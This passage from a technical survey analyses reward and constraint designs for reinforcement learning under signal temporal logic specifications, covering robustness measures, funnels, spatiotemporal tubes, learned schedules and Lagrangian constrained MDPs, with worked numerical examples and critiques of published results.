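For an "always" formula, the dense reward depends on history. In the cart-pole task, the pole had to stay within 12° (0.209 radians) and the cart within 2.4 units, and the reward at each step was the worst margin so far. If the pole wobbles at step 10 and its margin drops to 0.05, no later reward in that episode can exceed 0.05. The same wobble at step 190 affects only the last few rewards. The agent observes the current positions and speeds but not the worst margin so far, so it can't tell whether an earlier wobble has already limited its reward.

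Hamilton also tried splitting the cart-pole formula into an angle part and a position part and adding their robustness values. The angle part could contribute at most 0.209 and the position part 2.4, so an agent that ignored the pole lost little reward. He then chose weights so that each part contributed at most 1. The weighted sum worked better than the unweighted sum, but the unsplit formula worked best.

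In another case study, he took cart-pole policies trained for 200 steps, some of which dropped the pole soon afterwards, and retrained them with STLGym to keep the cart and pole closer to the centre. In his example episodes, the retrained policies kept the pole balanced to step 500. Finally, he used F G[0,10](|θ| < 0.5) to test an actual time bound on the pendulum. The agents learned to satisfy it, though some kept the pendulum upright much longer than others. He again supports this with a few example episodes rather than a satisfaction rate.

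### Why the minimum hides progress

The robustness of an "and" is the minimum over its parts, so improving any part other than the worst one leaves the score unchanged. If ten margins are all −1 and the agent raises nine of them to 0, the robustness is still −1. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. It makes exploration harder because the score doesn't show the agent that it is making progress. "Always" has the same problem, since it is an "and" over time, and "eventually" has a similar one, because only the best moment counts.

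Averaging the margins would make every improvement raise the value, but the sign would no longer show whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. In the cart-pole task, suppose the cart is 0.1 units from the centre and the pole is leaning 0.02 radians past its limit. The margins are 2.3 and −0.02, so their average is 1.14 even though the trajectory violates the formula. Smooth approximations can also get the sign wrong, though by a smaller amount. If all ten margins under an "eventually" are −0.01, the log-sum-exp formula with β = 50 gives about +0.036, while the true maximum is −0.01.

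Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no scoring rule for "and" can be smooth everywhere, have the right sign, and return x when every margin is x. Suppose one margin is 0 and the other is positive. The score must be 0, because it has to change sign when the first margin does. So raising either margin alone from (0, 0) leaves the score at 0. If the rule is smooth, raising both by a tiny amount ε must then change the score by much less than ε. But the score of (ε, ε) should be ε, so the rule can't be smooth at (0, 0).

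They therefore settled for a rule that is smooth except where two margins tie for the minimum. Let m be the smallest margin and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. When m is negative, the score is

Σ m e^(rᵢ) e^(ν rᵢ) / Σ e^(ν rᵢ)

The constant ν controls how closely the score follows the minimum, and they used ν = 3. When m is positive, the score is a weighted average of the margins in which the smallest count most. The following table compares the rule with the minimum, the plain average and an earlier proposal, the arithmetic-geometric (AG) measure. When any margin is negative, AG averages the negative margins and counts the positive ones as 0. (Varnai and Dimarogonas print it the other way round, which would give violations a positive score.)

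| Two margins joined by "and" | Minimum | Average | AG | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 and −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.93 |
| −1 and 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| −1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.00 |

Their rule rewards the second margin's first improvement, from −1 to −0.5, but the score falls as that margin keeps rising. They show that this is unavoidable for any rule with all the properties they want, which also include staying between the smallest and largest margin and scaling in proportion to the margins. In practice, the rule encourages the agent to raise all the margins together.

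Their experiment was a patrol with continuous motion. A robot with a top speed of 1 had to visit two circles of radius 0.2 at least once in every 4 seconds, over a 10-second run, while using as little energy as possible. The learning method was a form of policy search that optionally starts from a controller that steers the robot towards a suggested schedule. They ran each combination 25 times and report how often the result was physically feasible:

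| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (ordinary robustness) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AG | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the new measure led to satisfaction 20 to 25 per cent faster than ordinary robustness. Without guidance, it succeeded in 15 runs and ordinary robustness in 21. With so few runs, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the new measure makes success more likely. AG also has the right sign and reflects partial progress, so its poor results are clearer evidence that these properties are not enough. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AG's jumps in value and generous reward for large margins misdirected the search.

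Researchers have continued to look for better measures. For example, *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and Saha, 2022) proposes its own quantitative semantics for generating rewards in real time.

### Tolerance to delays

These measures all concern the size of the margins, whereas temporal robustness measures how far a trajectory can shift in time before the verdict changes. The signal 0, 2, 5, 3 satisfies F[0,3](s > 4) at time 2. Delaying it by one step and repeating the first value to fill the gap gives 0, 0, 2, 5, which still satisfies the formula. With a two-step delay, the 5 arrives at time 4, after the deadline, so the signal can be delayed by at most one step. For a violating trajectory, temporal robustness is negative, and its size shows how far the trajectory can shift and still violate the formula.

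*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 study whose satisfaction rates appear in the previous section, trains agents for this kind of tolerance. The designer picks a delay δ, and one version of the method aims to maximise the probability that a trajectory satisfies the formula under every delay up to δ. The other aims to maximise the expected value of the worst robustness over those delays. At each step the program checks the current window and the δ windows before it, so the agent's state must store δ extra samples. The step counts as a success only if all these windows satisfy the inner formula. The program then turns the result into an exponential reward, which has the fault described earlier.

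For an outer F, the check is stricter than the definition of temporal robustness, although the paper treats the two as equivalent. The signal 0, 2, 5, 3 tolerates a delay of one step, but only one of its samples is above 4. With δ = 1, the check requires two consecutive samples above 4, so the agent earns no extra reward. The check effectively requires the agent to reach the goal and stay there for a while. In the reaching task, the formula required two steps in the storage area, and the trained robot stayed until the end. The check encourages this, but so does summing rewards, since every further step in the area adds more reward.

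In the reaching task with δ = 2, the agent trained on the probability objective satisfied the formula with the required tolerance in 96.3 per cent of test trajectories, and the agent trained on worst-case robustness did so in 95.0 per cent. Both figures are less than one percentage point below the plain satisfaction rates. Patrolling with δ = 1 was harder, and the figures fell to 55.0 and 56.8 per cent, 9 to 10 points below the plain rates. The experiments didn't include an agent trained on the same grids without the tolerance requirement, so the results don't show how much of the tolerance came from the method. The simulations also contained no actual delays, and the program instead calculated the tolerance from each finished trajectory.

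### Reward, bonus, penalty or cost

STLGym and the slice method use the monitor's value as the only reward, which works when the formula describes the whole task. Often the robot also has a job to do, such as making deliveries, and the formula limits how it may do it. The designer can then combine the two in several ways:

| Use of the monitor | The agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Sole reward | the monitor's value |
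| Bonus | task reward plus a weight times the monitor's value |
| Penalty | task reward minus a weight times the violation |
| Cost | task reward alone, among policies whose expected violation stays within a budget |

A bonus based on robustness continues to reward extra margin after the robot has satisfied the formula. A delivery robot might therefore wait in the centre of a charging station when it could be delivering parcels. A penalty applied only to negative robustness avoids this. Varnai and Dimarogonas minimised the sum of energy and such a penalty in their experiment.

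With a fixed weight, however, a penalty is a price, and the agent will pay it if the task reward is high enough. Suppose a robot earns 1 per delivery and pays a penalty λ for each run that violates the formula. It can be idle, careful or hasty:

| Policy | Deliveries per run | Violation rate | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 20 | Score, λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
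| Careful | 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.8 | −10 |
| Hasty | 14 | 30% | 11 | 8 | −586 |

With λ = 10 the hasty policy scores higher, because its four extra deliveries outweigh the 2.9 points of extra penalty. With λ = 20 the careful policy scores higher, and with λ = 2,000 the robot does best by doing nothing. The right weight depends on the scale of the task reward and on the probabilities in the table, which the engineer doesn't know before training. If the company later triples the reward per delivery and leaves λ at 20, the scores become 29.8 for careful and 36 for hasty, and the robot again violates the formula in 30 per cent of its runs.

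Designers usually deal with this by trial and error. In a driving simulation, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained an agent to balance speed, collision avoidance and a preference for the right lane. They tried several settings of the rewards and penalties, and changing the value attached to staying out of the right lane changed how often the agent satisfied the right-lane formula.

With a cost, the engineer sets the acceptable violation rate directly. A budget of 10 per cent rules out the hasty policy, however large the reward per delivery. The best policy is then to be hasty in a random 31 per cent of runs and careful in the rest. This averages 11.2 deliveries and violates the formula in exactly 10 per cent of runs. No fixed λ makes this mixture the only best policy. At λ ≈ 13.8 it ties with both pure policies, and at any other value one of the pure policies scores higher. Algorithms for constrained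 problems therefore often adjust λ during training.

The budget limits the violation rate only if the cost counts violations. Requiring the expected robustness to be at least 0 lets good runs offset bad ones, as in the earlier example of a policy that fails in 60 per cent of its runs. If the cost measures only the shortfall of failed runs, a budget of 0.05 on the average shortfall still allows a policy to miss by 0.1 in half of its runs.

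Counting violated windows is safe but can be too strict. Every run that violates the patrolling formula has at least one violated window, so capping the average at 0.05 violated windows per run keeps the violation rate at or below 5 per cent. But the cap also excludes a policy that fails in only 1 per cent of runs if it violates all 13 windows whenever it fails, since that averages 0.13 violated windows per run.

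## Time-dependent targets derived from the formula

An engineer can decide in advance when the agent should satisfy each part of the formula, then reward it for being in the right region at the right time. For example, the formula F[0,160] A and F[0,160] B requires the agent to visit both regions within 160 steps. If the plan is to be in A at step 35 and in B at step 120, the reward at step 20 can depend on the distance to A and the reward at step 100 on the distance to B. The agent's state must then include the current time, and perhaps a record of completed visits, but not a stored window of past states.

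A schedule like this is stricter than the formula. A robot that visits B at step 50 and A at step 90 satisfies the formula but misses both scheduled visits. So it matters who chooses the times and what they know about the robot when they choose.

### A required margin that rises over time

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a 2017 method from control engineering. Their reward compares the robot's current margin with a required margin that rises over time. Let ψ be a condition without temporal operators, and let ρ_min and ρ_max be its lowest and highest possible robustness. The required margin at time t is

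q(t) = q_end − (q_end − ρ_min) e^(−lt)

It starts at ρ_min, which every state meets, and rises towards q_end, a value the engineer picks between 0 and ρ_max. The engineer also picks the time t* at which the required margin reaches 0, which fixes the rate:

l = (1/t*) ln((q_end − ρ_min)/q_end)

The reward at each step is ρ(s_t) − q(t), the current margin minus the required one. (The paper calls ρ_max − q(t) the funnel, and prints its value at t* as 0. It should be ρ_max.)

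Suppose a robot on a line from 0 to 10 must get past 8 within 10 steps, written F[0,10](x > 8). Its margin is x − 8, which ranges from −8 to 2. With q_end = 1.5 and t* = 10, l is about 0.185. The table follows a robot that starts at 0 and moves one unit per step:

| Step | Required margin | Robot's margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.00 | −8 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −5.07 | −6 | −0.93 |
| 5 | −2.27 | −3 | −0.73 |
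| 8 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2 | 2.00 |

The robot satisfies the formula at step 9 even though it was below the requirement for much of the time before that. Staying above the requirement is sufficient for satisfaction but not necessary.

For G[a,b] ψ, t* is a, so the margin must be positive from the start of the interval. For F[a,b] ψ, t* can be any time in the interval, but the requirement keeps rising afterwards, so the reward requires the robot to reach the region and stay there until b. The method also covers "reach, then stay" formulas and such requirements joined by "and". The program switches from one requirement to the next if their intervals don't overlap, and takes the minimum of the rewards if they do. The method doesn't cover patrolling, because its formula puts an "eventually" inside an "always".

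The rising requirement has less influence than it appears to in the table. Since q(t) depends only on time, it subtracts the same total from every policy's return when episodes have a fixed length. The best policy for a single requirement therefore maximises the sum of the margins, whatever the values of q_end and t*. With several requirements in sequence, the schedule matters only because it sets when the reward switches regions.

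This sum can favour a policy that violates the formula. In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to be within 2 units of the point (25, 25) from step 900 to step 1,300, and within 2 units of (30, 30) from step 1,600 to step 2,000. The reward switches to the new region at step 1,300. A robot that leaves early loses some margin before the switch but gains margin for the rest of the crossing. The points are about 7.1 units apart. If the robot crosses in a straight line at constant speed and has travelled h units by the switch, its total undiscounted loss is proportional to h² + (7.1 − h)². The loss is smallest at h ≈ 3.5, which is 1.5 units outside the region the robot should still be in. With discounting, the best departure is later. Saxena and colleagues report that the trained robot's margin followed the funnel, so the robot didn't leave the region early in the run they plot.

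Their pseudocode for overlapping intervals contains a fix, perhaps by accident. It initializes the minimum to 0, which caps the reward at 0. Exceeding the requirement then adds no reward, and only a run that never falls below the requirement gets the maximum total.

When Saxena and colleagues removed the rising requirement q(t) from the wheeled robot's reward and kept the switch, the robot failed to learn the task. Both rewards have the same best policies in fixed-length episodes, so q(t) must have helped training, unless the difference was chance. They show only one trajectory for each reward, so chance can't be ruled out.

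They also trained agents on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a ball-in-cup task and a robot arm, and ran one policy on a real wheeled robot. They report example runs rather than satisfaction rates. They compared the funnel method with the flag method of Venkataraman and colleagues on a task that required staying within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps. After about four hours of training each, the funnel agent's robustness was 0.938 and the flag agent's was 0.102. This mainly shows that an agent keeps a larger margin when the reward includes the margin. The task starts at time 0, so the requirement has no time to rise. The task also has no nested operators, so neither agent needs memory.

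### Tubes through space and time

A spatiotemporal tube is a region of the state space that moves and changes size over time. It is valid for a formula if every trajectory that stays inside it has positive robustness. In September 2026, Jagabathula and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for staying inside such a tube. They took the tubes from two 2025 papers by Das, Choudhury and Jagtap. The tubes in *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* have box-shaped cross-sections, and those in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* have ball-shaped ones.

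The "full class" consists of formulas that combine predicates with "not", "and" and a time-bounded "until", nested to any depth. "Or", F and G can be defined from these operators. Tubes should cover the whole class because a trajectory with positive robustness can move slightly at every moment and still satisfy the formula, so a thin enough tube around it is valid. However, a solver may not find the tube, and a given robot may not be able to follow it.

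The construction works as follows:

1. The engineer writes the tube's boundaries, or its centre and radius, as polynomials in time with unknown coefficients.
2. The program lays a grid over the times and the positions within the tube, so that every point is within a distance ε of a grid point.
3. A solver looks for coefficients that give the tube a minimum width and positive robustness at the grid points. It minimises a number η, which is negative when all the conditions hold with room to spare.
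4. The program accepts the tube if η + Lε ≤ 0, where L limits how fast the conditions can change between grid points.

In one example, a robot had to shuttle between two regions, then reach a third and stay there, while avoiding two obstacles. The solver took about a minute and found η = −0.12. With L = 0.88 and ε = 0.1, η + Lε = −0.12 + 0.088 = −0.032, so the tube passes the test. On a benchmark with two nested visits, the ball-shaped version took 0.5 seconds in total, compared with 4.9 for boxes.

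The proof for the ball-shaped tubes has a gap. It covers only trajectories that keep the same relative position in the tube, such as always a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, but a trajectory can change its relative position over time. The condition for boxes has the same form. Suppose a robot must be between 4 and 16 at time 1 or at time 2, and the tube runs from 0 to 10 at time 1 and from 10 to 20 at time 2. A trajectory along the bottom is at 0 and then 10, so it succeeds at time 2, and one along the top is at 10 and then 20, so it succeeds at time 1. Every trajectory with a fixed relative position succeeds with a margin of at least 1. But a robot at 2 and then 18 stays inside the tube and is outside the required range at both times.

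The gap doesn't affect "always" requirements, because the fixed positions together cover every point of the tube at every time. For an "eventually" or an "or", the engineer can check the tube separately by finding one time or one branch for which the whole cross-section meets the condition.

Das and colleagues also prove that their controllers keep the robot inside the tube. For boxes, the robot must start inside the tube and have as many inputs as state variables, and the engineer must know in which direction the inputs act. The control signal grows without limit near the walls, so a real motor may not be able to supply it. The controller for balls needs a model of the robot, and its design also does not account for input limits.

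Jagabathula and colleagues replace the controller with a neural-network policy whose outputs can't exceed the robot's limits. They train it with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The agent observes the full state and the time step. For a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is k(r(t) − |x − c(t)|), where k is a positive constant. For a box, the reward is a weighted sum of the distances to the nearer wall in each coordinate, with a distance counted as negative outside the tube.

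They prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if it stays inside a valid tube, which follows directly from the definition. They do not prove that the trained agent stays inside the tube, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

The reward does little to keep the agent inside the tube. As with the funnel, r(t) adds the same total to every policy's return in a fixed-length episode, so the best policy minimises the total distance from the centre line. The same holds for boxes, because the distance to the nearer wall is half the width minus the distance from the centre. If the tube narrows beside an obstacle, the agent has no more incentive to stay near the centre there than in open space. The box reward can also be positive outside the tube, because it sums over coordinates. In a tube 6 units wide in one coordinate and 2 in the other, a robot that is centred in the wide coordinate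 but 1 unit beyond a wall in the narrow one gets 3 − 1 = 2 if both weights are 1. Using the minimum over coordinates instead would make the reward negative whenever the robot is outside the tube.

The experiments cover three simulated systems:

- **A wheeled robot** had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds and reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, while avoiding obstacles. Training took about an hour.
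- **A cart-pole** had to swing its pole up within 5 seconds, then visit two regions at set times with the pole balanced. Training took about 15 minutes.
- **A spacecraft** had to reach one of two regions between 7 and 8 seconds and a final region between 14 and 15 seconds. The trained policy kept its control torque within 700 newton-metres, while the controller of Das and colleagues exceeded that limit.

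Jagabathula and colleagues report success on all three but show example trajectories rather than satisfaction rates. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when it should have been in its first target region. They see its recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down outside the tube, but acknowledge that such excursions could cause collisions in safety-critical settings. None of the three formulas nests one temporal operator inside another, so the experiments don't test the harder formulas in the full class.

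### Learning which times work

Meng and colleagues made the times part of the learning problem in October 2025. Their method, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), splits the formula into regions to reach or stay in, called subgoals, and regions to avoid, and leaves the undecided times as variables. Take this formula:

F[0,10](A and F[5,20] G[0,5] B) and G[0,40] not O

The outer "eventually" requires the robot to visit A at some step τ₁ between 0 and 10. The inner one requires it to be in B τ₂ steps later, where τ₂ is between 5 and 20, and to stay there for 5 steps. With τ₁ = 8 and τ₂ = 12, the robot must be in A at step 8, be in B from step 20 to step 25, and avoid O until step 40.

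The agent's state contains the system state, the clock, a count of completed subgoals, a marker for whether a stay is in progress, and a flag for each region to avoid. The policy also receives the chosen times. The reward at each step includes the margin for the current subgoal, 20 points for completing a subgoal, 20 for completing the task, and a penalty for entering a forbidden region. The agent also receives a reward at the end of the episode based on the formula's robustness.

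The stay marker checks only the beginning and end of the stay, so the progress count treats the subgoal as complete even if the robot leaves B after step 20 and returns by step 25. The margin and the final robustness reward discourage leaving.

Meng and colleagues train the policy with PPO, which also trains a critic, a network that predicts the total reward from a given state and schedule. They use the critic to search for promising schedules by repeatedly changing one of the times by a single step. The search accepts any change that raises the predicted reward, and accepts a change that lowers it by d with probability e^(−d). In each round of training, half of the schedules are random, 40 per cent come from this search, and 10 per cent are earlier schedules that produced high robustness. After training, the program picks the schedule with the highest predicted reward and runs the policy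 once.

The critic's search works poorly on its own. In an ablation on a simple point robot, it gave a success rate of 54 per cent, against 80 per cent for random schedules alone and 89 per cent for the full mixture. Combining the search with the earlier high-robustness schedules, but no random ones, gave 81 per cent. Meng and colleagues suspect that the search alone settles too early on schedules that happen to score highly under an untrained critic. The standard deviation over seven seeds was 9 to 10 points for both random schedules and the full mixture, so the benefit of guidance on this system is plausible but not certain.

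The main benchmark has ten formulas in each of five simulated environments, with seven training runs per formula. Success rates are averages over formulas and 512 starting states. The baselines were adapted versions of the τ-MDP and the F-MDP, a recurrent network, an evolutionary search called the cross-entropy method, and a method that computes gradients through the simulator. Each baseline had ten attempts per starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had only one attempt.

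- **Point robot.** TGPO with guided search succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases, and the best baseline, the τ-MDP, in 84.1 per cent.
- **Wheeled robot.** Most baselines did well on the simpler formulas but struggled on the harder ones. The τ-MDP was much worse here than on the point robot.
- **Robot arm.** The gradient method was a strong baseline.
- **Quadrotor.** TGPO reached 86.5 per cent, while most baselines stayed below 10 per cent. The gradient method was much worse than on the robot arm.
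- **Four-legged robot.** TGPO reached 61.6 per cent. Most baselines again stayed below 10 per cent, and the gradient method didn't work at all.

The gaps on the last two systems are too large to be chance, but the methods differ in more than the schedule. TGPO also rewards the agent for getting closer to the current subgoal, whereas the τ-MDP and the recurrent network received only the final robustness as a reward. In the point-robot ablation, removing the distance reward lowered TGPO's result from 89 to 50 per cent. Comparing TGPO with a baseline that uses a reward machine and distance rewards, like that of Balakrishnan and colleagues, would have shown how much the schedule itself contributes.

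The benchmark tasks are easier than their labels suggest. The four-legged robot already had a trained walking policy, so every method only had to choose points for it to walk to. Of the five formulas labelled "multi-layer" in each environment, only two nest temporal operators more than two deep, and two have no nesting at all.

### When the schedule is wrong

Suppose a robot must visit A and B within 10 steps, in either order, written F[0,10] A and F[0,10] B. It needs 4 steps to reach A, 7 to reach B, and 4 to travel between them. There are 121 ways to assign a whole-number time to each visit, but the robot can meet only six of these schedules: A at step 4 with B at 8, 9 or 10; A at 5 with B at 9 or 10; and A at 6 with B at 10. Someone who doesn't know the travel times could easily pick one of the other 115 and make a feasible task impossible.

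With funnels, no choice of times works for this formula as written, because both requirements remain in force until step 10 and the robot would have to be in A and B at once. The engineer must first split the interval by hand, for example by requiring A by step 5 and B between steps 6 and 10. If A's interval ran until step 7, the robot would have to stay in A until then and couldn't reach B before step 11. Saxena and colleagues give the allowed range for t* but no procedure for choosing it.

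The tube solver chooses the times, and it accounts for the positions of the regions but not the robot's speed. It could produce a tube that leaves A at step 8 and arrives in B at step 10, even if the robot cannot move that fast. Das and colleagues include an optional limit on the slope of the box boundaries, but they warn that it can prevent the solver from finding a tube even when valid, steeper ones exist. As printed, the limit also applies only to rising boundaries, so a tube can still fall arbitrarily fast. If the tube is too fast for the robot, the agent of Jagabathula and colleagues follows it as closely as it can and may violate a formula that it could have satisfied with another tube.

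TGPO learns about travel times from experience. If half of 512 schedules are random, about 13 of them would be feasible in the example, and the critic can learn from those. For the four-legged robot, Meng and colleagues plotted the critic's predictions for a task with two regions to visit in either order. The predictions were low when the first visit came before about step 40 or when the two visits were too close together, and high in two separate areas, one for each order. But for one formula and one seed on the point robot, some schedules with high predictions led to low robustness.

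The search also gets harder as the number of time variables grows, and Meng and colleagues tested at most five. The patrolling formula, which the method excludes, would need 26 because it requires two visits in each of 13 windows and each visit needs its own variable.

Even a good schedule can become a bad one if the robot departs from it during a run. Suppose a tube for the patrolling task puts the robot in A at even steps and in B at odd steps. At step 4 the robot is in A, but it then drifts to C, the cell next to both regions, instead of reaching B. It must now go to B at step 6, but the tube is in A at that step, so the reward steers the robot to A. An agent with flags or a stored window has the information it needs to go to B and still complete the task.

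TGPO has a similar weakness. If the schedule puts the visit to A at step 35 and the robot arrives at step 36, the visit still satisfies F[0,160] A, but the progress count doesn't advance, and the agent never gets credit for later subgoals. Because the critic takes the current state as an input, a program could search for a new schedule after a missed visit, but the published method keeps the schedule fixed for the whole run.

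## One formula as a constraint on a separate objective

When a formula only limits how a robot does its job, the engineer has to decide how strictly the limit applies. Researchers have used three versions:

- Every trajectory satisfies the formula.
- The satisfaction probability is at least p.
- The expected total of an STL reward, such as −1 for each violated window, is at least l.

The strictest constraint requires every trajectory to satisfy the formula, which noise often makes impossible. In the grids used by Kalagarla and colleagues, an attempted move leaves the robot in place about 2.3 per cent of the time. Every move in a run could fail this way, so no policy satisfies a reaching formula in every trajectory. Ikemoto and Ushio first state their problem with the strict constraint, then replace that constraint with a threshold on the expected STL reward.

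If the constraint only sets a minimum probability of satisfying the formula, the robot can meet it by randomising between policies. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 at a cost of 6 per run, and another satisfies it with probability 0.9 at a cost of 8. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between them satisfies the formula with probability (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, at an average cost of 7. It meets a requirement of 0.7, even though in half of its runs it follows a policy that would not meet the requirement on its own.

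If resting has zero cost, the robot can lower its average cost further by skipping some runs. It could follow the careful policy in 78 per cent of runs and stay at home in the rest, which also gives 0.7 at an average cost of only 6.2. The robot can also give up partway through a run when the outer operator is "always". Once a window has failed, the run can no longer satisfy the formula, so the lowest-cost policy stops patrolling. These policies are correct solutions to the problem as stated, so an engineer who wants the robot to keep trying has to specify that separately.

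### Satisfaction as a state to reach

The 2021 method of Kalagarla and colleagues minimises an expected cost, such as fuel, subject to a required satisfaction probability. The flags for the subformulas already tell the program whether the latest window satisfied the inner formula. A final flag combines these verdicts:

- It stays blank until the first window is complete, and then takes that window's verdict, 1 or 0.
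- With an outer G, it then becomes the smaller of its old value and each new verdict.
- With an outer F, it becomes the larger of the two.

If the first four verdicts are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the final flag takes the values 1, 1, 0, 0 under an outer G and 1, 1, 1, 1 under an outer F. Each verdict arrives one step late, so an episode runs one step past the formula's horizon, to time 15 on the patrolling task. The trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when the flag is 1 at that last step.

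The reward described earlier is 1 when an episode ends with the flag at 1, so the expected reward is the satisfaction probability. Both the cost and the requirement are expected totals on the augmented state, so the problem is a constrained MDP.

### A game between a policy and a multiplier

Let C be a policy's expected cost, D its violation probability and l = 1 − p the permitted violation probability. The Lagrangian combines them with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

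L = C + λ(D − l)

Kalagarla and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks the policy to make L small and the other picks λ to make L large. For a fixed λ, the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because λ acts as a fine for each run that violates the formula. Each round of the game has three steps:

1. Q-learning looks for the best policy under the current fine.
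2. The program runs that policy 5,000 times and records how often the robot is in each state and takes each action at each time step.
3. The program computes D from these frequencies and updates λ.

The update rule, called exponentiated gradient, is

λ ← B λ e^(η(D − l)) / (λ e^(η(D − l)) + B − λ)

where η is a learning rate and B is the largest value λ may take. The multiplier starts at B/2. With B = 20, η = 1 and a permitted violation probability of 0.3, a policy that violates the formula in 50 per cent of runs moves λ from 10 to about 11.0. A policy that violates it in 10 per cent of runs moves λ to about 9.0.

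There may be no single λ that produces the right policy. Near the critical value, Q-learning may return the policy that does better on the objective in some rounds and the one that better satisfies the formula in others. The algorithm therefore outputs an average over all rounds instead of the last policy.

The program averages visit frequencies, not action probabilities. Suppose the careful policy always passes through cell X and turns north there, while the low-cost policy never visits X. The low-cost policy's table still lists an action for X, which may be useless because the robot never needed it. Averaging the action probabilities would make the robot take that action in half of its visits to X. With visit frequencies, the low-cost policy contributes nothing at X, so the robot always turns north there. The final policy chooses each action in proportion to its averaged frequency. Apart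 from estimation error, its cost and satisfaction probability are the averages over the rounds.

### The error terms

Kalagarla and colleagues prove that the final policy nearly meets the requirement at nearly the lowest cost. Their bounds include four sources of error: Q-learning may not find the best policy for the current λ, the estimated visit frequencies may be off, λ needs many rounds to settle, and the cap B limits how heavily the algorithm can penalize violations.

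The cap allows an excess violation probability of up to 2c(H + 1)/B, where c is the highest cost of one action and H + 1 is the number of actions in an episode. On the patrolling task, c is 2 and there are 16 actions, so this bound is 64/B. Reducing it to 0.01 requires B = 6,400.

Raising B increases another term in the bound on the excess cost, which is (c + B) times the error in the visit frequencies. Estimating a single probability near 0.5 from 5,000 runs gives a standard error of 0.007. Multiplying that by 6,402 gives about 45, but no patrol can cost more than 32. The theorem therefore describes what happens with unlimited rounds and samples, and can't explain why the method was accurate in the experiments.

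### Thresholds and measured results

The experiments used two tasks from earlier work. In the first, F[0,7] G[0,1] (x > 4 and y > 4), the robot has to reach a corner of a 36-cell grid and still be there one step later. The second is the patrolling task on 16 cells. A straight move has a cost of 1, a diagonal move has a cost of 2, and resting has no cost. Kalagarla and colleagues estimated each policy's satisfaction and cost from 10,000 trajectories. For comparison, they computed an optimal cost by linear programming with known transition probabilities.

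| Task | Required satisfaction | Measured satisfaction | Measured cost | Reported optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and stay | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
| Reach and stay | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
| Patrol | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

All but one of the satisfaction figures meet their requirements. The exception, 0.897, is one standard error short, so the shortfall may not be real. The robot violates the patrolling formula in 30 per cent of runs because the requirement allows it and moving less reduces the cost.

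The reported optimal cost of 5.881 can't be right for the action costs stated in the paper. A robot could follow the policy for the 0.9 requirement in five runs out of nine and rest throughout the other four, which gives a satisfaction probability of 0.5 at a cost of 5/9 × 7.494 = 4.16. A correct linear program over randomised policies would find this mixture or one with a lower cost. Either the code used different costs or the calculation left out such policies. If the stated costs are correct, the learned policy is at least 51 per cent above the optimum, not 6.8 per cent as reported. The paper gives only one threshold for patrolling, so the same check isn't possible there.

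The paper also doesn't report the number of rounds or Q-learning episodes, so the method's sample efficiency is unknown. Just evaluating the policies takes 5,000 episodes per round.

### Two critics for continuous motion

The neural-network method that Ikemoto and Ushio published in 2022 also treats the formula as a constraint. Their τ-CMDP is a τ-MDP with two rewards. The task reward depends on the newest state and the action, and the STL reward depends on the stored window. In practice, flags replace the window. The agent maximises its expected discounted task reward while keeping its expected discounted STL reward at or above a threshold l.

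The design has one network, the actor, that chooses actions, and a separate critic to predict the discounted total of each reward. Training adjusts the actor to increase

task critic + κ × STL critic

where κ is the Lagrange multiplier. At each learning step, the program also compares the STL critic's prediction at starting states with l. It raises κ if the prediction is below l and lowers it, though never below 0, if the prediction is above.

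Ikemoto and Ushio combine this method with two existing algorithms. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns one action for each state and adds noise only to explore. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a distribution over actions, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution random. The bonus is part of the task critic's total, so κ doesn't scale it. The multiplier rule is the same in both algorithms, except that SAC averages the prediction over its random actions.

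In the experiments, κ starts at 1 and changes slowly. The Adam optimiser takes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate, which is 0.00001, so κ can reach about 7 at most over the 600,000 training steps. The final policy is the latest network, not an average over training. DDPG can't randomise once training ends, and SAC draws each action from a bell-shaped distribution around one value, so neither is well suited to choosing randomly between two behaviours before a run and keeping to that choice throughout.

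This arrangement is now routine in safe reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combining a reward critic, a cost critic and an adaptive multiplier as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

### What the threshold means

The main task is the 1,000-step patrol described earlier, G[0,900](F[0,99] region 1 and F[0,99] region 2). With β = 100, the exponential reward is almost 0 for a satisfied window and −1 for a violated one.

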